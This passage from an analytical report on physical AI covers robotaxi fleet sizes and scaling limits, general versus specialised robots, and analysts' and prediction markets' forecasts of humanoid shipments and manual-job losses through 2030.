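| Tesla | 1,556 | 25 November 2026 | Cars registered in Texas |
| WeRide | about 1,300 | end of April 2026 | Whole fleet |

The Chinese company Pony.ai aims to have 3,500 cars by the end of 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, and to operate in 20 cities, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*. WeRide, also Chinese, had nearly 750 cars in October 2025, according to its *Global Expansion Accelerates* (2025), and about 1,300 six months later. Each car took more than 17 orders a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to WeRide's *WRD 3.0 Becomes China's First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026).

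The Chinese technology company Baidu also runs a large robotaxi service, Apollo Go, which was giving more than 250,000 rides a week by late 2025, according to Baidu and Uber. Baidu (2026) reports that the service had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. Waymo's cars drove about 54 million kilometres (33.3 million miles) in California alone in the same months, more than Baidu's did worldwide.

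Tesla started later but has registered cars quickly. It began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a human monitor in each, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. When Texas first published its register of driverless vehicles in late May 2026, Tesla had 42 cars on it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Six months later it had 1,556 registered, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*.

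However, a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had about 500 cars in Texas at the start of September, but Waymo had 1,154 on the register a month later. Tesla's mileage is also low for the size of its fleet. When it launched its Cybercab on 3 September, Tesla claimed one million miles without a human monitor, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Tesla has since claimed 10 million autonomous miles, without saying how many were supervised.

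### What held driverless cars back

The world's car factories could easily have made more robotaxis. The four fleets in the table total about 9,600 cars, and the car industry makes that many in less than an hour on average. Waymo spent most of its first decade making the software reliable enough to remove the driver. Humanoid makers have to solve a similar problem and also build a new industry.

Reliability still matters once the service is running. Waymo stopped using California freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level, then rose 24% in September as freeway access returned.

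Permits have caused shorter delays, at least where governments want the service. Baidu (2026) reports that it received a permit to test without a safety driver in Dubai in January 2026, started paid rides there in March and joined the Uber app in August. California's regulator approved a Waymo expansion in mid-August that raised the number of counties in its reports from five to 18. Tesla has put most of its cars in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. The federal road-safety agency is asking whether Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, meets national standards, so a car that Texas allows could still face problems elsewhere.

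Waymo seems to have had enough cars in California recently. It drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of its miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. Tesla also seems to have had cars waiting. Its count of registered Cybercabs stayed at 573 for about three weeks, then rose by 200 in a day. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) describes a video of more than 50 Cybercabs parked in a Dallas lot before the service opened there.

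It is harder to tell how much depots limit growth. Robotaxis need a place to charge and workers to clean and repair them, and operators have to arrange both in every new city. Baidu opened an operations hub in Dubai in January 2026, two months before its first paid rides, but Baidu had only just received its test permit, so the hub may not have delayed the launch.

Supervision is no longer a major limit for Waymo. Its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. With around 2,100 cars, that is less than once per car per day. If each case took five minutes, a car would need about four minutes of help a day, compared with 96 minutes for each robot in the earlier cost example, where one supervisor looked after ten humanoids. If humanoids became as independent as Waymo's cars, supervising them would cost almost nothing.

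Making a profit could be a bigger problem. Pony.ai had an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter of 2026. WeRide's operating loss in the first quarter was nearly four times its revenue. These losses include spending on research and expansion, so they don't show that each ride loses money. But growth still depends on investors being willing to keep funding the losses.

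By the end of 2030, robotaxis could be routine in many large cities and absent from most of the world. Suppose there are about 10,000 at the end of 2026. If the number then grew by 50% a year, as fast as Waymo's September rides in California grew, there would be about 50,000 four years later, enough to give roughly 40 cities as many as San Francisco has now. If it doubled every year, there would be 160,000, and if it tripled, 810,000. Even 810,000 is less than 1% of a year's car production, so factories would have little trouble supplying the cars.

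Some companies are planning for many more autonomous vehicles. WeRide and the computer maker Lenovo expect to deploy 200,000 over five years. Tesla has announced a building at its plant near Berlin where it could make up to a million Cybercabs a year, starting in 2029. If the factory takes as long to ramp up as other new plants do, it would reach only part of that capacity by the end of 2030.

### Better software for machines that already exist

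The most promising way around manufacturing delays is to install better software on machines that people already own. A company can send an update to a million machines in a few days, without building a factory or waiting for gear reducers. If physical AI spreads much faster than expected from the production figures, software updates will probably be the reason.

Old factory arms usually need new hardware before a robot foundation model can control them. The arms can measure the angles of their joints, but many have no camera to find an object that has moved and no sensor to measure how hard they are pushing. The gripper may hold only one kind of part. The controller may be designed to run stored programs, not to take new commands from a model many times a second. An owner can add cameras, a force sensor, a computer and a more versatile gripper, but someone has to install them and recheck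 the safety of the whole workstation, because the arm's movements are no longer fixed in advance.

Once this equipment is in place, an AI model can adapt to an unfamiliar arm, as Physical Intelligence's π0.7 did when it folded shirts on industrial arms. This suggests that developers won't need to collect a large new dataset for every old type of arm.

But most of the 5 million industrial robots are already in use. An arm that welds car doors can't pack boxes during the same shift, however good its software. Better software could add work only by using idle hours or by speeding up the arms' current tasks. If a tenth of these robots worked one extra shift a day, that would be 500,000 machines, nearly nine times the number of humanoids shipped by September 2026. The extra work would be useful, but small relative to the world economy.

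Reusing old arms also saves less money than it seems to, because the arm is a fairly small part of the cost of owning a traditional robot. Most of the cost comes from setup and re-engineering. Software that made setup easier would therefore help sell new arms as well as improve old ones. Manufacturers already make more than 600,000 arms a year and could expand production, which gives them a large head start over humanoid makers.

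Cars are better candidates because most private cars are parked for most of the day. Two companies already run driverless software on ordinary car models. Waymo adds its own sensors and computers to the Jaguar I-PACE, which made up 874 of its 1,321 registered cars in Texas in mid-November. Tesla uses the Model Y, which it also sells to the public. It had registered 734 in Texas by 18 November and didn't need a new factory to make them.

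Tesla's approach could spread as quickly as a software download, whereas Waymo's requires a workshop to modify each car. If a million Tesla owners let their cars give four rides a day, the cars would provide 28 million rides a week, more than 50 times Waymo's reported minimum of 500,000.

In early October 2026, however, Tesla's robotaxi software wasn't yet available to private owners. The cameras and computers in older cars may not be able to run it. A car with no driver also needs backup braking, steering and power, because nobody can take over if one of them fails. Owners would have to arrange cleaning and charging, and insurers and regulators would have to accept cars that no fleet operator inspects every day. Tesla has also been opening its own service one city at a time, which suggests the software isn't ready to work everywhere.

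Humanoids don't offer this shortcut yet, because so few of them exist.

### One general machine or many specialised ones?

Specialised machines are usually cheaper for a job that many customers need done. They have fewer parts, and engineers can design them around one movement. A fixed arm needs about a quarter as many motors as a humanoid, and wheels are cheaper than legs. But someone has to pay for a new design for every job.

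A simple formula shows when that is worth doing. Let F be the cost of designing the specialised machine, c the cost of making each one, and g the price of a humanoid that does the same job equally well. The specialised machine is cheaper if customers need more than this number:

F / (g − c)

Suppose a specialised machine costs $2 million to design and $20,000 per unit to make. If a humanoid costs $100,000, the specialised machine is cheaper once customers need more than 25. If the humanoid's price falls to $22,000, which the learning curve suggests would happen after about 6 million humanoids have been made, the specialised machine is cheaper only if customers need more than 1,000. Cheaper humanoids would therefore take over the rarer jobs first, while common jobs such as moving boxes would stay with specialised machines. AI could also favour specialised machines by reducing the cost of design.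 If that cost fell to $200,000, a specialised machine would be cheaper than even the $22,000 humanoid for any job that needed more than 100 machines.

Supporters of humanoids reply that one general machine gains more from mass production. If ten specialised designs shared the market equally, each would have a tenth of the production experience, or about 3.3 fewer doublings of cumulative output. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, each design would cost about 2.1 times as much as it would with the whole market. This is an advantage for humanoids, but a specialised machine with a quarter of the motors could still be cheaper. Different machines can also share motors, batteries, cameras and software, so much of the experience gained from making one also applies to the others.

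A general robot also spends less time idle. If a small bakery has two hours of loading, one hour of packing and three hours of cleaning a day, three specialised machines would sit idle most of the time, while one humanoid could do all the work. It could also use the bakery's existing doors, stairs and tools. These arguments are strong for homes and small firms but much weaker for a large warehouse, which has enough of each task to keep a specialised machine busy and whose operator can change the building to suit it, as Amazon does.

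Tesla's robotaxi service shows how a company can start with a general machine and then move to a specialised one. Tesla began with the Model Y, which suits families, luggage and human drivers, and then added the Cybercab, which has two seats and no controls for a driver. Musk defends the design by saying that cars carry about 1.2 people on average and that a two-seater can cover roughly 90% of passenger miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla plans a larger driverless Model Y for bigger groups. By late November 2026, it had more Cybercabs than Model Ys on the Texas register.

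Humanoids in warehouses could follow the same path. An employer might buy a few because it can test them in many jobs without changing the building. If they end up moving the same containers nearly all day, the employer might replace them with wheeled arms that do it for less. Humanoids would then help physical AI spread without becoming very common themselves. They would keep the jobs that are too varied for a specialised machine, but today's robots are still unreliable at unfamiliar work. Until that changes, most growth in physical AI is likely to come from machines built for one job.

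## What do forecasters expect, and how have their forecasts fared?

Market analysts mostly expect manufacturers to ship between 450,000 and 1.2 million humanoids in 2030. That would put roughly one to two million in use at the end of the year, close to the upper limit of the "scarce" level. Analysts have often underestimated total shipments, while robot companies have usually overestimated their own production.

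### Analysts' forecasts for 2030

In April 2026, IDC forecast more than 510,000 shipments in 2030 (IDC, *From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026). By October it had raised that forecast by almost half, to more than 750,000. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million (GDN Online, 2026), and Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone (Global Times, *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*). Bank of America's forecast is the highest of the group, at 1.2 million (Fortune, 2026).

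| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Humanoids shipped per year | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 1.2 million | 2030 |
| IDC | April 2026 | over 510,000 | 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | 446,000 (China only) | 2030 |
| Smart Analytics Global | second half of 2026 | 500,000 | 2030 |
| IDC | October 2026 | over 750,000 | 2030 |
| Interact Analysis | 2026 | over 700,000 | 2035 |

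Interact Analysis expects the commercial turning point only in 2032 and thinks the industry will take until 2035 to reach roughly the level IDC expects in 2030. Some analysts are far more optimistic. BCG found projections for 2030 ranging from under 1 million humanoids a year to more than 6 million.

Most of these firms assume that growth will slow sharply. Going from 60,000 humanoids in 2026 to 750,000 in 2030 means doubling about every 13 months, compared with every six to eight months in 2026. They assume this even though they have a commercial reason to forecast high. Many of their clients make robots or invest in them, and a booming market helps the firms sell their research, advice or financial services.

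Morgan Stanley probably also expects buyers to move from small robots to larger, more capable ones. It values the Chinese market at $2 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2030, or about $40,000 per robot in 2026 and $34,000 in 2030. On Todd's learning curve, that much growth would cut the price of the same robot by about 60%. The bank may instead expect costs to fall more slowly than that. IDC also expects a shift to larger robots. In April it forecast growth of about 120% a year for wheeled humanoids and over 95% for full-size two-legged ones, against nearly 95% for the whole market, which implies slower growth for smaller models.

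### From shipments to robots in use

To estimate the installed base, suppose that shipments start at 60,000 in 2026 and grow by the same factor, r, every year. The total shipped from 2026 to 2030 is then:

60,000 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)

For shipments to reach 500,000 in 2030, r must be about 1.7, which gives a total of 1.1 million. The roughly 19,000 humanoids shipped in 2024 and 2025 barely affect that total. The table's last column uses Todd's assumption that a robot lasts three years, so it counts only robots shipped from 2028 onwards as still in use.

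| Shipments in 2030 | Yearly growth factor | Total shipped, 2026 to 2030 | In use at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.70 | 1.1 million | 1.0 million |
| 750,000 | 1.88 | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 1.2 million | 2.11 | 2.2 million | 2.0 million |
| 6 million | 3.16 | 8.7 million | 8.5 million |

Smart Analytics Global's forecast is therefore at the upper limit of "scarce", and IDC's latest is slightly above it. Even 1.5 million humanoids would be only one for every 2,400 employed people. The 6 million at the top of BCG's range would produce a "noticeable" total. No forecast in the table is close to 100 million.

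Total shipments through 2030 depend less on the timing of growth than on how many units ship in 2030 itself. If shipments tripled in 2027 and growth then slowed so that they still reached 750,000 in 2030, the total would be about 1.7 million instead of 1.5 million. To reach a total of 5 million with steady growth, manufacturers would have to ship about 3.2 million in 2030, more than four times IDC's October forecast.

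### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts have been wrong by that much before. *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027*, published by the research firm Omdia in July 2024, forecast that shipments would reach 38,000 in 2030. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and just over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, passing Omdia's 2030 figure four years early.

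Omdia's starting number was too low, but that explains only part of its error. Its growth rate of 83% a year implies about 1,000 shipments in 2024, whereas IDC's figures imply about 3,000. Starting from 3,000, growth of 83% a year would still have produced only about 10,000 shipments in 2026, less than a fifth of the likely total.

The baseline forecast in RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (April 2025) was lower still, at just over 40,000 shipments in 2032, worth $2 billion. Manufacturers will pass that number in 2026. However, the forecast implies an average price of about $50,000, compared with just under $30,000 in IDC's figures for 2026, so it may have been based mostly on large working robots. Factories and warehouses will take only about 10,000 humanoids in 2026 if their share of shipments stays the same, so 40,000 in 2032 could still prove a reasonable forecast for working robots.

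One forecast that appears to have failed was probably misprinted. I-Connect007 reports that the research firm Berg Insight expects shipments to grow from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, or 63.7% a year. Manufacturers had passed the 2026 number by the middle of that year. But growing from 16,000 to 26 million at 63.7% a year takes 15 years, not 14, so the 16,000 is almost certainly the figure for 2025, when it would match Counterpoint's count.

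Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments twice within six months, from 14,000 in January to 28,000 and then, by June, to 50,000. The last figure looks about right. If the world total is about 54,000, Chinese companies will make roughly 51,000 of them and Chinese customers will buy roughly 42,000.

Other forecasts for 2026 look too high. Bank of America expected 90,000 shipments, two-thirds more than Counterpoint's figures suggest, although a broader count that included small, cheap models might come closer to 90,000. Smart Analytics Global's forecast of around 60,000 would require manufacturers to ship about 41,000 in the second half, more than twice as many as the firm counted in the first half.

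Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, set some odds too low and others too high. In June 2025, Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* gave a 74% chance of 100,000 humanoids and a 43% chance of 500,000. If the question covers all humanoids ever made, 74% was too low, because the total should reach about 73,000 by the end of 2026. The 43% looks too high, because makers would have to build about 427,000 in 2027, eight times as many as in 2026. The market also gave a higher chance of 10,000 robots (91%) than of 5,000 (88%), an inconsistency that suggests few people were trading.

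Companies' own targets have mostly been too high. Foxconn and Agility have fallen far short of theirs, and Tesla probably missed its target for 2025.

Total shipments can beat forecasts even when most companies miss their own targets, because a forecaster doesn't have to pick which maker will succeed. A company's target depends on one design, one factory and one group of customers, and executives have reason to set it high when they are looking for investors.

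Omdia's error is a good reason not to treat IDC's forecast of 750,000 as an upper limit for 2030. If that forecast were five times too low, manufacturers would ship 3.75 million humanoids that year and about 5.8 million in total from 2026 through 2030, enough to be "noticeable". But analysts made their worst underestimates before the Chinese boom and have since raised their forecasts, which could easily be too high now.

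### Forecasts of what robots will be able to do

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, hosts a series of robotics questions launched with Epoch AI. Rivière, who co-wrote Epoch's production study, posted them. The table shows the site's forecasts as of mid-October 2026. For the first three questions, the date is the central estimate.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
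|---|---|---|
| When will commercially available robots be able to build IKEA furniture on their own? | November 2029 | 32 |
| When will they be able to build a personal computer on their own? | February 2030 | 23 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
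| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 40 |

The first two dates are late if robots are to be in wide use by 2030. A robot that can assemble furniture from instructions could do a lot of light factory work, but if it arrives in November 2029, companies will have only 13 months before the end of 2030, too little time to add many robots. The forecasts are quite uncertain, though, and come from a few dozen people.

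A $500 billion project would cost about five times the rough estimate for expanding production to three million humanoids a year. It could also start in 2030 and deliver its first robots years later. Forecasters think demand could grow much faster in a war. On the military question, they saw a one-in-four chance of a million ground vehicles a year, although Ukraine deployed about 15,000 in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026.

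Forecasters are more confident about cheap robots. In July 2026, 112 people on Metaculus put the chance at 74% that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be sold for less than $20,000 before 2030. In October 2025, the forecast was about 45%, with about 70 forecasters. Price is hardly an obstacle, since the Unitree G1 already costs $13,500. The outcome depends on how well the robot has to learn from video and how strictly Metaculus judges it. The site lists uncertainty about the criteria among the reasons for a higher probability. A cheap robot that learned a few simple tasks from video might meet them without being much use to an employer.

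Forecasters are divided on household robots. In October 2025, 53 people on Metaculus (2024) gave August 2032 as their central estimate for a reliable, general household robot. On Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 people expected total sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031, down from 4.7 million in 2024, when the question had 17 forecasts. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number of humanoids of every kind that IDC's forecast implies. It looks too high unless millions of households buy robots that aren't yet reliable, or unless "domestic tasks" includes companionship and play.

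In October 2025, 161 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoid robots by the end of 2027. Tesla has since started its production line, so 18% now seems too low, but the company could still fail if mass production means tens of thousands of finished robots.

### What expert panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In its best-known result, from spring 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it arrives this century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence only in terms of work that is mainly non-physical, so the forecast is of little use for robots.

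The panel's "rapid progress" scenario includes robots, with AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The average expert thought 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

The 23% is the share of the panel that experts expected to choose the "rapid" scenario, not the probability that robots will match people by 2030. The institute's report presented it as a probability until a reader objected. An expert could be certain that robots will remain clumsy in 2030 and still expect a quarter of the panel to choose that scenario because AI has improved so much at office work. The result does show that experts take very fast progress seriously.

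The same experts have been too cautious about software. In April and May 2026, they predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Robot software could also improve faster than experts expect.

### Manual jobs

If robots were about to do much of the world's physical work, forecasters should expect fewer manual jobs. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of forecasts on American employment, gives these figures for 18 October 2026, with all changes relative to 2025.

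| Occupation | Median change by 2030 | Middle half of the 2030 forecast | Median change by 2035 | Forecasters (2030, 2035) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and movers | −3.1% | −11.1% to +5.2% | −9.2% | 37, 44 |
| Janitors and cleaners | −2.0% | −7.7% to +3.5% | −6.8% | 34, 45 |
| Construction workers | +3.5% | −6.2% to +12.4% | −1.1% | 33, 43 |

Forecasters expect small losses by 2030 and most of the decline after that. They have become more pessimistic about construction, for which an earlier version of the Metaculus dashboard showed growth of 4.7% by 2035. These numbers depend on the economy and on how much people build and ship, as well as on robots.

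Rivière, who is also one of Metaculus's professional forecasters, explains the small losses in Metaculus's *Laborers and Movers*: "If you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." A 3.1% fall in 7 million jobs is about 215,000 jobs. A humanoid working two shifts at half of human pace would do about 2,500 hours of human work a year, or 1.25 full-time jobs, so replacing those workers would take roughly 170,000 humanoids. An 11.1% fall would take more than 600,000, over half the humanoids that Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies worldwide. Humanoids alone probably couldn't replace that many workers, but warehouse vehicles and other machines could do some of the work.

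Nathan Metzger, another of the professional forecasters, considers it "nearly inevitable" that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky thinks humanoids are still experimental because they are slow, expensive and bad at handling objects. Both views are compatible with a small loss of jobs by 2030, since a good robot that goes on sale in 2029 would barely affect employment the following year.

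Jobs can last for years after a technology has made them obsolete. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives the example of Americans who processed photographic film and prints. Their number took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half, although digital cameras had already replaced most film. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Lee and Cotra's disagreement about robots is partly of this kind, because Lee would expect a long delay between a capable prototype and wide use.

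### Why shipments can beat forecasts while useful work falls short

Omdia was wrong about shipments partly because it misjudged who would buy the robots. It expected car plants to be among the first users, and it correctly warned that most humanoids were still in trials and that large-scale use was a few years away. But universities, theme parks and data-collection centres bought tens of thousands, because they didn't need robots that could do a worker's job.

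Manufacturers shipped 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, the number Omdia had forecast for 2030. By a rough calculation, though, the ones in factories and warehouses would do only about a fortieth of the work that someone reading the forecast in 2024 might have expected. That reader might have imagined all 38,000 in factories, working two shifts at half of human pace and doing the work of about 47,500 people. But if the first-half shares held, only about 6,700 of the robots shipped went to factories and warehouses. If each of those ran as many hours as the robots in BMW's pilot, at half of human pace, together they would do the work of about 1,100 people.

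On the prediction market Manifold, the probability that a reliable and general household robot will be developed before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% by December, in a year when humanoid shipments grew about sixfold. Traders evidently did not take this growth as a sign that household robots were close.

Investment can also rise without useful work. State of AI, which wrongly predicted that funding for humanoids would trail off, describes its mistake as "being right about the product and wrong about the capital". It now looks at whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots, and how often a person has to step in. These measures would be much better guides to useful work than shipments, but few companies publish them.

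Brooks argues that technologies such as household electricity and container shipping needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy. Several million humanoids in warehouses would be a far smaller change, so his examples don't rule out "noticeable" use by 2030. They are a stronger reason to doubt that robots would change the economy as soon as they arrived.

Useful work could also grow much faster than shipments if software improved. A factory humanoid that runs for as few hours as those in BMW's pilot, at half of human pace, does about 340 hours of human work a year. If it ran two shifts at 80% of human pace, it would do 4,000 hours, nearly 12 times as much. In that case, a forecaster could predict shipments perfectly and still underestimate robots' effect by assuming they would always work as little as they do in pilots.
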